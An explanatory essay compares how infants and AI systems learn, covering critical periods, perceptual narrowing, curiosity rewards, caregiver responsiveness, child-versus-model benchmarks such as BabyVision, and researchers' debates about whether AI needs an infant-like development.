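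Young babies' views change slowly and contain few edges. When Sheybani and colleagues chose frames with similar numbers of edges from every age, or trained on single frames without movement, most of the difference between the two orders disappeared. The natural order therefore probably helped because the first pictures were simple. Two other learning methods also benefited from the natural order, but less.

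The benefit shrank as training got longer. This may be why Aw and colleagues found that their world model did about as well whether one child's video was in order of age or shuffled. The effects of the visual diets last longer. On the SAYCam video, Cai's networks were still ahead of the ordinary networks after both had stopped improving. Lu's networks preferred shape from a simulated age of about 20 months until the end of training. But the filters on their pictures kept changing throughout the simulated 25 years, so it is unclear whether the preference would last through long training on unfiltered pictures afterwards.

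Presenting experience in a good order seems to speed up learning more reliably than it improves final performance. Filtering the training pictures can permanently change which features a network relies on, probably because it removes information as well as rearranging it.

### How a critical period opens and closes

In animals, experience at the wrong age can have effects that no later experience reverses. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed that closing one of a kitten's eyes for a few days in its fourth or fifth week left most cells in its visual cortex responding only to the other eye. Closing an adult cat's eye for months did not have this effect.

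In the visual cortex of mice, this critical period opens when inhibitory neurons mature. Takao Hensch and his colleagues studied mice that could not make enough GABA, the main chemical that inhibitory neurons use to quieten other cells. In these mice, the critical period did not open at the normal age, but diazepam, a drug that strengthens GABA's effect, opened it, even when they were adults. One explanation is that without enough inhibition, the cortex's spontaneous activity drowns out differences between the signals from the two eyes, so connections from the eyes can't compete on the basis of what each eye sees.

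Experience also affects the timing of the critical period. In animals raised in the dark, the visual cortex stays immature for longer and its critical period closes late. The period therefore depends on a biological programme that needs some input to run normally.

Several molecular brakes help to close the critical period. A mesh of proteins and sugars forms around many inhibitory neurons and stabilises their connections, and proteins in myelin limit the growth of new ones. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and his colleagues dissolved the mesh in adult rats. Closing one eye then shifted the cortex's responses towards the other eye, as it does in young animals, so the adult brain had evidently kept some of its ability to change. This makes it less surprising that synapses in the mouse visual cortex keep accumulating after the critical period has ended.

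### Losing foreign speech sounds

Human babies go through a milder change with speech. In their first months they can distinguish many sounds that their own language doesn't separate, but by their first birthday they are worse at this and better at the distinctions their language uses. Psychologists call this perceptual narrowing. The specialisation in human faces between six and nine months is another example.

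Patricia Kuhl and her colleagues tested American and Japanese babies on the English sounds "r" and "l", which Japanese does not distinguish. At six to eight months, both groups detected a change from one sound to the other about 64 per cent of the time. At ten to twelve months, the American babies did so 74 per cent of the time and the Japanese babies 60 per cent.

Babies keep the sound distinctions of the language they hear, but exposure may not determine when they lose the others. Marcela Peña and her colleagues studied babies born about three months early, who had heard speech outside the womb for about three months longer than full-term babies of the same age since conception. If the loss depended only on the amount of speech heard, it should have come sooner after conception in the premature babies. Instead, both groups' brain responses to foreign sounds declined at the same age since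 conception, which suggests that the brain must reach a certain maturity first.

Narrowing is only a partial loss. Japanese adults can improve at telling "r" from "l" with a few weeks of practice, though most don't reach the level of native English speakers.

### Do networks have critical periods?

Artificial networks don't have inhibitory neurons that mature or a mesh that forms around them. If these networks still show critical periods, learning alone may be enough to cause one.

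Alessandro Achille and his colleagues found such an effect in networks that classify small photographs. They blurred each picture by shrinking it from 32 pixels across to 8 and enlarging it again, which removed most of the detail. They trained the networks on the blurred pictures for a set number of passes, then on the originals for another 160. The final error was about 18 per cent after 140 blurred passes, compared with about 6 per cent for a network that had never seen blur. Blur that ended within the first few dozen passes raised the error much less.

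Networks first trained on upside-down pictures recovered almost completely, and early training on pure noise did less lasting harm than early training on blur. An upside-down picture still has sharp edges, so the features a network learns from it remain useful. A network trained on heavy blur builds its first layers around coarse patches, and later layers come to depend on them.

The team measured how easily a network could still change using Fisher information, which reflects how much small changes to its connections alter its output. Fisher information rose early in training and then fell, and short periods of blur did the most lasting harm while it was high. Cai and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall during their infant diet and compared it with Rakic's synapse counts from monkeys. The curves look alike, but a network's sensitivity to small changes is a very different quantity from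 a number of synapses.

Early blur did lasting damage in these experiments but not in the visual diets, and the treatments were very different. Achille's blur left only 8 distinct pixels across each picture and ended suddenly, sometimes after most of the network's learning was over. Cai's blur was mild, on pictures 224 pixels wide, and was removed in stages during the first 30 per cent of training. Early blur probably helps or does little harm if it is mild and brief, and probably causes lasting damage if it continues until the network has organised itself around it.

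### Second languages in language models

Language gives a different result. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, looked in language models for two effects of age seen in people. One is that a second language is harder to learn after childhood. The other is that children who stop using their first language can lose it entirely, which seldom happens to adults. The paper cites a study of Koreans adopted into French families, some as late as age eight, who as adults no longer recognised Korean.

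The researchers trained models from scratch on pairs of languages, such as German and English. Some models trained on both languages from the beginning. Others finished all their training on the first before starting the second, with the amount of text in each language kept the same. Unlike human adults, the models that learned the languages one after the other did as well in the second as models that learned both together, or better. Also unlike adults, they forgot the first language once training on it stopped, however much of it they had been trained on.

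Constantinescu and colleagues could produce the human pattern by making the model less able to change. When the second language began, they added a penalty for altering connections that were important for the first. The one-parameter example of catastrophic forgetting shows how this works, with the two languages as tasks A and B. With a penalty of strength $k$, training on the second language minimises

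$$(\theta-4)^2 + k(\theta-2)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{4+2k}{1+k}$$

With no penalty, $\theta$ ends at 4 and the error on the first language is 4, as before. With $k=3$, $\theta$ ends at 2.5, where the error is only 0.25 on the first language but 2.25 on the second. The same loss of flexibility therefore protects the first language and makes the second harder to learn. Both effects appeared in the full models.

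The language models learned a first language without then showing a critical period, so successful first-language learning does not always bring one on. This is only weak evidence that biology causes the critical period in humans, because brains and language models differ in many other ways. The models learned from text, so they never had to acquire an accent, which is among the hardest things for a late learner. Adults also often have less contact with a new language than children do, and less reason to fit in with its speakers.

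Achille's networks and the language models differ in whether early learning was useful later. A model trained on German has already learned much about sentences that also applies to English, while a network trained on heavily blurred pictures has learned features that don't suit sharp ones. The psychologist Rachel Mayberry found something similar in deaf adults. People who had learned to speak as children, then lost their hearing and learned to sign late, signed better than people who learned to sign at the same age with little earlier language. Some of the harm from learning to sign late therefore comes from having no first language to build on.

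That cannot explain why hearing immigrants who already speak Korean well have more trouble with English if they arrive as adults. For them, a biological loss of flexibility is a more plausible explanation, and the evidence from mice and premature babies shows that brain maturity can control when experience has its effect. But the age at which language learning declines is uncertain. In 2018 Joshua Hartshorne and his colleagues analysed an online grammar quiz taken by about 670,000 people and estimated that the ability to learn grammar stays high until about 17, much later than most earlier estimates. Many people leave school or start work around then, so even a sharp decline at 17 could have a social cause.

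## How do exploration and caregivers shape what infants learn?

Babies choose where to look from birth, and later what to touch and where to go. Adults add to this experience by talking, replying and handing them things. Researchers can blur or reorder a child's recorded video, but the child has already chosen much of what it shows. A network trained on the video is exposed to the results of these choices without practising making them.

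### When do babies look away?

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, tested whether babies avoid things that are too predictable or too surprising. In the first experiment, 42 babies aged seven to eight months watched animations of a box that opened repeatedly. The probability that the box contained a toy was different in each animation. The animation ended when the baby looked away for a second.

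To measure surprise, the researchers used an ideal learner, a formula that predicts each event from the ones before it. If event $i$ has happened $c_i$ times in $n$ openings, and $N$ different events are possible, then

$$P(i) = \frac{c_i + 1}{n + N}, \qquad \text{complexity} = -\log_2 P(i)$$

Suppose the toy has appeared four times out of four. The learner gives a fifth appearance a probability of 5/6, so another appearance carries 0.26 bits of information. An empty box has a probability of 1/6 and carries 2.58 bits. Babies were least likely to look away at about 1.25 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 42 per cent.

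The effect was small in this experiment, where an event one standard deviation more or less complex than average raised the chance of looking away by about 5 per cent. It was stronger in a second experiment, in which 30 babies watched toys pop out of three boxes. In that experiment, a formula that tracked how often each toy followed another predicted the babies' behaviour better than one that only counted each toy's appearances. Neither experiment tested whether babies learned more from the events that held their attention.

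### Exploring a toy that breaks the rules

Babies do not turn away from a toy that seems to pass through a wall, even though this is extremely surprising. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants’ learning and exploration*, studied 110 babies aged 11 months. Forty first saw a toy roll towards a wall behind a screen, or saw someone hide a toy behind one of two screens. Half the babies then saw a possible ending, while the others saw the toy turn up on the far side of the wall or behind the wrong screen.

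An experimenter then moved the toy up and down while a sound, such as a squeak, played in time with it. When the babies later heard the sound, those who had seen an impossible ending looked more towards the toy that had made it. The others showed no sign of learning the connection. All the babies had the same ten seconds to look at the ending, so longer looking cannot explain the difference. Ten more babies saw an impossible event and then a lesson about a different toy, and they did not learn its sound. Surprise therefore seems to have helped babies learn about the surprising object, rather than making them more alert in general.

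In the last experiment, another forty babies had a minute to play with the toy from the event and a new one. Babies who had seen an impossible event preferred the toy from that event. They also tended to bang a toy that had passed through a wall and to drop one that had appeared to float. Each of these groups had only ten babies, and the result for dropping just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

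Babies who bang or drop a toy may be testing a hypothesis, or they may only be trying to make the strange event happen again. In *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, Perez and Feigenson (2022) first replicated the preference for the surprising toy with 46 babies. Other babies then saw the same event, but afterward the experimenter turned the wall around to reveal a large hole in it. These babies no longer preferred the toy, and the longer they had looked at the hole, the more they ignored the toy. A third experiment gave the same result. This is good evidence that babies were looking for an explanation, although it comes from the same laboratory as the original finding.

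Babies lose interest in improbable boxes but pursue impossible toys. One likely reason is that a computer chose the boxes' contents at random, so there was nothing to explain. A toy that passes through a wall may have a hidden property, and a baby who picks it up might find it.

### Walking without a destination

Moving around gives babies much more control over what they experience, but it also leads to falls. The average of 17 falls an hour in *How Do You Learn to Walk?* included toddlers with months of practice. *The Costs and Benefits of Development* (Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 2014) compares babies who had just started walking with experienced crawlers of the same age. The first three rows of the table describe 12-month-olds and the last two describe 13-month-olds.

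| Average per hour | Experienced crawlers | New walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 636 | 1,456 |
| Distance | 100 metres | 297 metres |
| Falls | 17 | 32 |
| Trips to distant objects | 4 | 12 |
| Times carrying an object | 6 | 43 |

New walkers fell nearly twice as often, but they also moved much more. When the researchers accounted for the extra movement, the difference in falls disappeared. The new walkers were still poor judges of danger. In the laboratory, they walked over the edge of a 90-centimetre drop in half the trials, and an experimenter had to catch them. Experienced crawlers of the same age judged drops to within a centimetre.

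Most of this walking has no obvious goal. Adolph, Hoch and Cole (2018) report in *Development (of Walking)* that only about 40 per cent of walks end at a person, place or object. Many walks last just one to three steps, 73 per cent follow a curve, and 82 per cent include steps backwards or sideways. Babies presumably walk for fun and get varied practice as a by-product.

In *Variety Wins*, Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues (2018) tested whether the variety in babies' walking paths is useful. They turned the paths of 15 babies into an hour-long training course for simulated football-playing robots, and trained other teams on straight lines, circles or squares. The team trained on babies' paths consistently beat each of the others over 1,000 matches. This team had an advantage because football players have to turn quickly and step in every direction. A second tournament was fairer, since every team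 trained on babies' paths, and the team with the most varied paths did best. The robots started with a working program for walking and adjusted only 25 of its settings, so the study shows that varied practice can improve walking, but not how babies discover how to walk.

### Rewarding a machine for curiosity

A reinforcement learner whose only reward comes from reaching a goal may wander for a long time without earning anything. Engineers therefore often add an intrinsic reward, which the agent calculates for itself. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) writes the total reward at time $t$ as

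$$r_t = r_t^{\text{e}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{i}}$$

where $r_t^{\text{e}}$ comes from the task, $r_t^{\text{i}}$ is the intrinsic reward, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts. The simplest intrinsic reward is prediction error. The agent predicts the next state of the world, $\hat s_{t+1}$, and earns more the further this is from the actual state, $s_{t+1}$:

$$r_t^{\text{i}} = \lVert \hat s_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

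A second kind rewards learning progress, the amount by which the error has fallen. If $e_n$ is the agent's error on its $n$th try at an activity, then

$$r_n^{\text{i}} = e_{n-1} - e_n$$

An agent in a room with a button and a television illustrates the difference. The button always turns on a light, which counts as 1. The television shows a pixel that is black (0) or white (1) at random. The agent starts by predicting 0.5 for both. Each button press halves the gap between its prediction for the light and 1. Its best prediction for the television is always 0.5, as with the Zero-shot World Model's grey pixel, so its squared error there stays at 0.25.

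| Try | Button: error | Button: progress | Television: error | Television: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | – | 0.250 | – |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.250 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error gets more reward from the television than from the button from the second try onwards, so it watches the television forever. If it is rewarded for learning progress instead, the television gives it no reward, and it presses the button until it has almost nothing left to learn there, then looks for something else. In 2018, Yuri Burda and his colleagues put a television with a remote control in a virtual maze, and an agent rewarded for prediction error became much slower at finding the goal.

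Progress is harder to measure than error. Errors vary from one try to the next, so a lucky guess can look like learning. An agent rewarded for progress can also earn reward by forgetting something and relearning it. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes an alternative that trains several predictors and rewards the agent when they disagree. After watching enough television, the predictors all settle on 0.5 and agree, but they still disagree about things they could learn with more experience.

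Kuno Kim and his colleagues at Stanford tested a reward for learning progress in a richer setting in 2020. Their simulated agent could look at objects that stood still, repeated a movement, moved at random or behaved somewhat like people. The agent divided its attention among the movements it could learn and didn't get stuck on the random ones. It built a better world model than agents with several other kinds of curiosity, including one based on disagreement.

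A reward for learning progress would produce Kidd's results, since a learner makes little progress on events that are fully predictable or fully random. But the results could also occur if babies found very complex events tiring. In 2020, Francesco Poli and his colleagues tested the role of learning progress more directly and found that eight-month-olds kept watching a sequence for longer while an ideal learner would still be learning from it.

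### Simulated babies

The body also limits what a learner can explore. MIMo is a simulated infant with two eyes, senses of balance and posture, and skin with more touch sensors on its hands than elsewhere. *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model* (2025) describes a version whose body and senses develop with age. The developers compared its growth with measurements of real infants and checked that at six months it could lift its head and legs while lying on its back.

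In *Baby Sophia*, Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2025) used intrinsic rewards to train a simulated infant to touch its own body and watch its hands, as real babies do in their first months. The agent went from random to coordinated movements without external rewards. The researchers attribute this purely to curiosity, but they chose in advance much of what the agent would find interesting by rewarding it for touching many parts of its body and following its hands with its eyes.

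Real babies also discover what their own movements do. A 2006 study cited in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* reported that when moving one arm set a mobile in motion, four-month-olds moved that arm more selectively than two-month-olds did.

Simulated bodies can also recover some of what a head camera misses. López, Kanazawa and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids*, filmed a six-month-old for about two minutes, made MIMo repeat the movements, and recorded what it touched and saw as it moved. MIMo's joints were on average 4.6 millimetres from the baby's. They also posed iCub, a child-sized robot, like a 25-week-old baby looking at its hand, and the hand filled most of the robot's view. The method estimates a baby's sensations, but the simulated body only repeats the baby's movements and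 doesn't choose its own.

These simulated infants mostly explore alone. *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (2026) adds an adult to generate the touch and sights an infant experiences during social interaction.

### Replies to babbling

Babies can learn from the effects of their voices as well as their hands. In 2003 Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West studied 30 babies of about eight months with their mothers. Half the mothers smiled at, moved closer to or touched their baby as soon as it made a sound. The others did the same things just as often, but with timing copied from another mother and baby. Only the babies who got immediate replies began to make more mature, speech-like sounds. The mothers' replies contained no speech, so the babies cannot have been copying them. Adolph and colleagues also report that babies make less mature sounds when parents reply late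 or in ways unrelated to what the baby does.

Babies may also learn foreign speech sounds better from someone who responds. *Eye contact may act as a learning "switch" for babies' brains* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2003 study in which nine-month-olds learned unfamiliar sounds from a live speaker but not from video of the same lessons. A live speaker differs from a video in many ways, including smell, depth and the possibility of touch. In 2014, Sarah Roseberry and her colleagues separated responsiveness from physical presence by teaching new verbs to 36 children aged 24 to 30 months. The children learned from an adult in the room and from an adult on a video call. They did not learn from a recording of a call with another child, so for them an adult's responsiveness mattered more than physical presence.

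Not every kind of learner needs replies. The agents that Raviv's team trained found most of the sounds of English in speech that included no replies to them. Unlike a baby, who can ignore a speaker, however, the agents had no choice about what to process.

### Naming what the child is looking at

An adult's reply helps a child learn words most when both are attending to the same thing, which psychologists call joint attention. Chen Yu, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, studies this by putting eye trackers on parents and children while they play. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes his laboratory as a furnished apartment with nearly 30 cameras.

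In 2012 Yu and Linda Smith gave toddlers and their parents unfamiliar toys with made-up names. Afterwards, the toddlers tended to know a name if the parent had said it while the toy was large and central in the child's view. The toy often looked large because the child was holding it close. This also hid much of the room, so the child had fewer possible meanings to consider. Such moments may be one way children learn words despite the poor match between speech and scene that Tan and colleagues found in everyday video. Even if adults only occasionally name what fills the child's view, those occasions are much easier to learn from than the average naming.

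In a more recent study, parents and toddlers read a picture book together. Oppenheimer reports that the child's pointing focused attention and narrowed down what a word could mean more than the parent's did, and that children learned words more efficiently when they led. This seems to conflict with the Lancaster study, in which children learned equally well whether or not they chose the topic. But choosing a picture in an experiment gives a child limited control, while pointing during reading also shows the parent what to talk about. Children may also point more at things they already half know, which would make their pointing look more helpful than it is.

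To test whether machines also benefit from the views that toddlers create, Yu and his colleagues trained image-recognition networks on video from toddlers' head cameras and from their parents' cameras, recorded in the same play sessions. The networks trained on the toddlers' video recognised the toys better. That video contained more large, clear views of each toy and a wider variety of unusual views. Orhan and Lake's networks also did somewhat better with video from children than from adults, but those recordings came from different places. In Yu's study, the room and toys were the same, so the difference came from what the wearers did.

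Adults also help babies keep paying attention. Wass, Noreika and colleagues (2018), in *Parental neural responsivity to infants’ visual attention*, recorded the brain activity of 12-month-olds and their parents, and found that the babies paid more attention to objects when playing with their parents than when playing alone. The parents' brain activity followed changes in the babies' attention. But an adult who isn't playing may prompt a different kind of exploration. Karen Adolph told Chodosh (2019) that toddlers took about 4,000 steps an hour when the adult with them didn't join in, compared with the usual 2,400.

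### Does eye contact switch learning on?

In July 2026 Victoria Leong and her colleagues published a study in *Nature Communications* that tested whether eye contact affects what babies learn. According to the University of Cambridge's *Eye contact helps infants tune in to speakers' brainwaves and learn language*, the team showed videos to 42 babies aged eight to ten months in Britain and Singapore. In the videos, a woman spoke three invented languages, each made of repeated groups of three syllables. She wore clear glasses for one language, partly shaded glasses for another and dark glasses for the third.

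The researchers then played phrases from each language and new made-up words. Looking times in this test showed that the babies had learned only the language whose speaker wore clear glasses, although they had watched all three videos for about the same time.

The team had recorded the speaker's brain activity while she made the videos, and recorded the babies' while they watched. The babies' activity followed hers only when they could fully see her eyes. How closely it did so predicted learning better than the babies' own brain activity did. The study extends *Speaker gaze increases information coupling between infant and adult brains* (2017), whose first experiment used videos with 17 babies. Because the speaker was on video, any influence could run only from her to the babies. The matching activity might help babies learn, or might just be a sign that they were following her speech.

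In 1996 Jenny Saffran and her colleagues found that eight-month-olds could learn which syllables went together from two minutes of synthetic speech, with no face to look at. So the remark by Kaili Clackson, one of the researchers on the new study, that without eye contact "nothing was going in" can't be true of speech in general. The babies in the new study had three languages to learn, so eye contact may help a baby choose between competing sources. The result also shows that babies can learn some language from a recording, so the need for a live, responsive speaker is less absolute than the 2003 study suggested.

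### Children and AI models with the same puzzle

Researchers can compare how children and machines explore by giving them the same causal puzzle. A common one uses a "blicket detector", a device that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are placed on it. One blicket may be enough, or the detector may need two together. Suppose neither block A nor block B lights it up alone. A learner who assumes that one blicket is enough will conclude that neither block is a blicket, but a learner who considers both rules will try A and B together.

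In a 2014 study by Christopher Lucas and colleagues, preschoolers worked out the two-block rule from a few demonstrations more readily than adults, who tended to assume that one block was enough. This fits Gopnik's suggestion that children consider less likely explanations.

In 2022 Eliza Kosoy and her colleagues, including Gopnik, built a virtual detector that both children and reinforcement learning agents could operate. The children explored quite differently from an agent that always chose the most informative test. That agent is a demanding standard because it needs a complete list of possible rules before it starts, and the children had to think of the rules themselves.

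In 2025, Anthony GX-Chen and his colleagues gave language models a text version of the puzzle. The models usually found the rule when one block was enough, but had much more trouble when the machine needed two, even with equally good evidence. Larger models and different prompts did not remove this bias. The models answered more like adults than children, perhaps because adults wrote most of the training text. The bias shrank when the researchers made a model list possible rules and eliminate those that the evidence contradicted.

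These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and AI has improved so much since then that the result is a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. The puzzle is also different for a model, which can read which objects matter and what it can do with them, while a child with a real machine has to notice that the blocks matter and the colour of the table doesn't.

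## Do AI systems need to develop the way infants do?

AI systems have gained broad abilities without anything like a childhood. Some researchers expect this approach to produce every ability that people have, while others think a machine must first watch the world, act in it, or have a caregiver.

### Scale, senses, action or care

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has argued since 2017 that a few general ingredients are enough, including computing power, plenty of varied data, long training, and an objective that keeps working as networks grow. He repeated this view in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that networks need far more data than people do, but said that pre-training falls somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning, because a network, unlike a baby, starts from random connections.

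Recent models are evidence for his view on ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, is its earlier K3 model with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot reports gains in all of them. In one trial, the model built a simulator of human walking and wrote a program to control the simulated body. At first the body collapsed within seconds, but eventually it walked for 11.2 seconds. Unlike a toddler, who learns to walk by falling over, K3.1 Pro improved the program by analysing test results and rewriting the code.

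In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six of the strongest models on tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

Yann LeCun thinks a machine has to learn how the world works from rich sensory data, mainly video, because text leaves too much out. In a 2022 interview he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a vastly more powerful language model would never learn it. By 2023 language models were answering such questions correctly, so text evidently contains more about the physical world than he thought.

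LeCun's broader claim is harder to test, because leading models now train on images as well as text. They remain well behind people at judging whether a filmed event is physically possible. LeCun's own approach has had some success with robots. In 2025 his group at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan movements for robot arms in laboratories it had never seen, and the arms picked up and moved objects in roughly 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. Sixty-two hours is very little practice with robots, but the million hours of video is more than sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake.

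Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, emphasizes learning through action. Supporters of scale often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods exploiting growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. But Sutton doesn't think language models are the right general method. He told Patel in September 2025 that they learn to imitate what people say, without a goal in the world or any way to find out whether an action worked. He said babies mostly try things, waving their hands and moving their eyes with nobody to copy. He also thinks understanding how a squirrel learns would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

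Infants fit this account only in part. They learn from the results of their own kicks and babbles, but they also specialise in human faces and native speech sounds, apparently without any reward. Learning from action can also take a huge amount of experience. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing itself, and after three days and 4.9 million games it was far better than any person. Someone playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. Adding a world model can reduce the experience needed. EfficientZero, a system from 2021, practised in its own predictions as well as in the game, and after two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games its median score slightly exceeded that of human testers. Language models also now get much of what Sutton asked for, since K3.1 Pro improved by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. But they mostly stop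 learning once people start using them, which he regards as a basic flaw.

Gopnik disagrees with the other three about what intelligence is. According to UCTV's *Three Ages, Three Ways of Thinking*, she argues that there is no single, all-purpose intelligence, and that being good at pursuing goals trades off against being good at exploring. Her July 2026 essay in The Humanist Review, *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, explains the limits of AI through stories about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child.

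In Gopnik's view, a machine with human-like intelligence would have to develop over time, and people or other intelligent agents would have to care for it (UC Berkeley News, 2026). In an account by the John Templeton Foundation, she compares current AI to the folk tale of stone soup rather than to the golem people often picture, a clay figure that comes to life and escapes control. In the tale, travellers promise to make soup from stones, then persuade the villagers to add vegetables and meat. In her version, technology executives promise intelligence from a few algorithms, and the public supplies the text, the ratings of answers and the clever prompts. She therefore calls large models "cultural technologies", like writing and libraries, which give people access to what others have worked out (quoted in Willison, 2025).

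Gopnik is right that language models get most of their knowledge from people, but they can do more than pass it on. In a 2023 study by Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik, children aged three to seven had to choose something to draw a circle with when they had no compass. A ruler usually goes with a compass, but a round-bottomed teapot works better. On puzzles like this, children chose the useful object about 85 per cent of the time, and GPT-4, the strongest model tested, did so about 76 per cent of the time. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and improve programs, found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The previous best method of its kind, from 1969, needed 49. AI systems have produced much bigger mathematical results since then. It is still unclear whether they can explore an unfamiliar physical world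 as well as a child can, and this is where Gopnik's claim about different kinds of intelligence is strongest.

### Can AI models see as well as a young child?

Two benchmarks compare AI models directly with children on simple visual puzzles. *KiVA* (2024), which Gopnik helped to design, uses toys and household objects instead of the abstract grids common in such tests. A picture shows an object changing in colour, size, number or orientation, and the child or model has to apply the same change to a different object. Children aged three to five did much better than the models of the time, including OpenAI's o1. The models could often identify what had changed, such as the number of toys, but had trouble working out how it had changed and applying the rule. Nobody appears to have published KiVA scores for the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear how current models compare with children.

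*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 388 visual questions that need little language or knowledge, such as solving mazes, counting hidden blocks, following tangled lines and matching shapes. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 per cent. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 per cent. On counting blocks it scored only 20.5 per cent, while the adults scored 100 per cent.

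Groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 took a shorter version with 20 questions. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro beat the three-year-olds but trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 points, or only four questions. All the children came from one school.

Chen and colleagues thought the models failed because they turned shapes into words. In one puzzle, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described each line's route in words, switched lines at a crossing and matched the cup and the apple core to each other's bins. Making a model larger didn't seem to be enough to solve the problem. In one family of models, a network with 8 billion parameters scored 13.1 per cent and one with 235 billion scored 22.2 per cent.

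Six months later, the gap had nearly closed. Moonshot published these scores with Kimi K3 in July 2026:

| Who or what took the test | Could write programs? | BabyVision score |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | No | 94.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (January 2026) | No | 49.7% |

Developers have released stronger models since July. The newer models in the table could write Python programs, for instance to enlarge part of a picture or trace a line pixel by pixel, whereas a child has to follow the line by eye. Access to Python may account for much of the improvement. On ZeroBench, another difficult visual test, it doubled the share of questions that Claude Fable 5 solved at least once in five tries, from 23 to 46 per cent. The children took only the short version, so we can't say what age a score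 of 90.5 per cent corresponds to.

Other tests suggest that AI vision is still uneven. The best score on PerceptionBench, Moonshot's own test of basic visual skills, was 59.7 per cent, though Moonshot gives no human score for comparison. In November, Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested how well models interpret scientific images, and the best, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64 per cent. Using tools more often didn't reliably raise scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol.

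The rapid progress on BabyVision is good evidence for Amodei's view that general methods can produce abilities that once seemed to need a child's kind of vision. But it isn't evidence about efficiency, because these models learn from far more pictures than any child sees. In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied efficiency more directly. They turned the visual parts of a US test battery for babies into ten tasks for machines, covering spatial reasoning, memory and vocabulary. A small network trained from scratch on infant-like data beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on some of them, though GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models would be harder to beat.

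### Is the comparison with infants a good one?

One objection is that brains and artificial networks learn by different rules. Engineers train most networks by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error. If $W$ is the table of connection strengths from a middle layer to the output, and $e$ is the error at the output, the signal sent back to the middle layer is (leaving out a factor for how responsive each unit is)

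$$\delta = W^{\top} e$$

The network therefore uses the same strengths in both directions. Real synapses carry signals mainly one way, and neuroscientists know of no way for a returning signal to copy the strengths of the outgoing connections. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and his colleagues replaced $W^{\top}$ with a table of fixed random numbers. Small networks still learned, because their forward connections gradually adapted to the random feedback. The method worked much less well in later tests on large collections of photographs.

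The difference in learning rules may be a reason to study brains more closely. In 2024 Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and their colleagues illustrated the difference with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. Its ear is injured, so it smells the salmon but doesn't hear the water. Backpropagation would weaken the connections behind both expectations, so the bear would also expect less smell the next time. In the rule that Song's team proposes for the brain, the neurons settle into activity that fits what happened before the connections change, which protects the expectation of smelling salmon. In simulations, networks that used this rule learned from fewer examples in several situations that animals face, such as learning one thing at a time. Nobody has shown that it works as well as backpropagation in a very large network.

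A second objection is that much of an infant's learning already happened through evolution, so a fair count of the infant's data would be enormous. Amodei makes a version of this objection when he compares pre-training with evolution. The genome is far too small to pass on more than compact rules, which partly answers it. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave another answer in a November 2025 interview. He accepted that evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, but pointed out that people also learn mathematics and programming from much less data than AI models do, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concluded that people may have a better way of learning. This is a strong argument, though people might be reusing older abilities, such as language and spatial reasoning, when they learn to program.

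Engineers built planes that fly without flapping their wings, and the most familiar objection is that they may likewise achieve intelligence without copying babies. The Wright brothers did, however, take a principle of control from birds. Wilbur Wright watched buzzards keep their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers built their aircraft to twist its wings in a similar way. Later designers replaced the twisting with hinged flaps that did the same job. Infants could be useful in the same way, if researchers can tell which of their features make learning efficient and which are incidental. Whether a machine needs to learn like an infant also depends on what it is for. Today's AI models know far more than any child, but they can't learn a language from ten million words, as a child can.

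### Who is trying to make AI learn from less?

Flapping Airplanes, a company named after this argument, launched in January 2026 with $180 million from investors and no product. It aims to train AI on far less data. Its founders treat the brain as proof that this is possible, but they don't plan to copy it closely.

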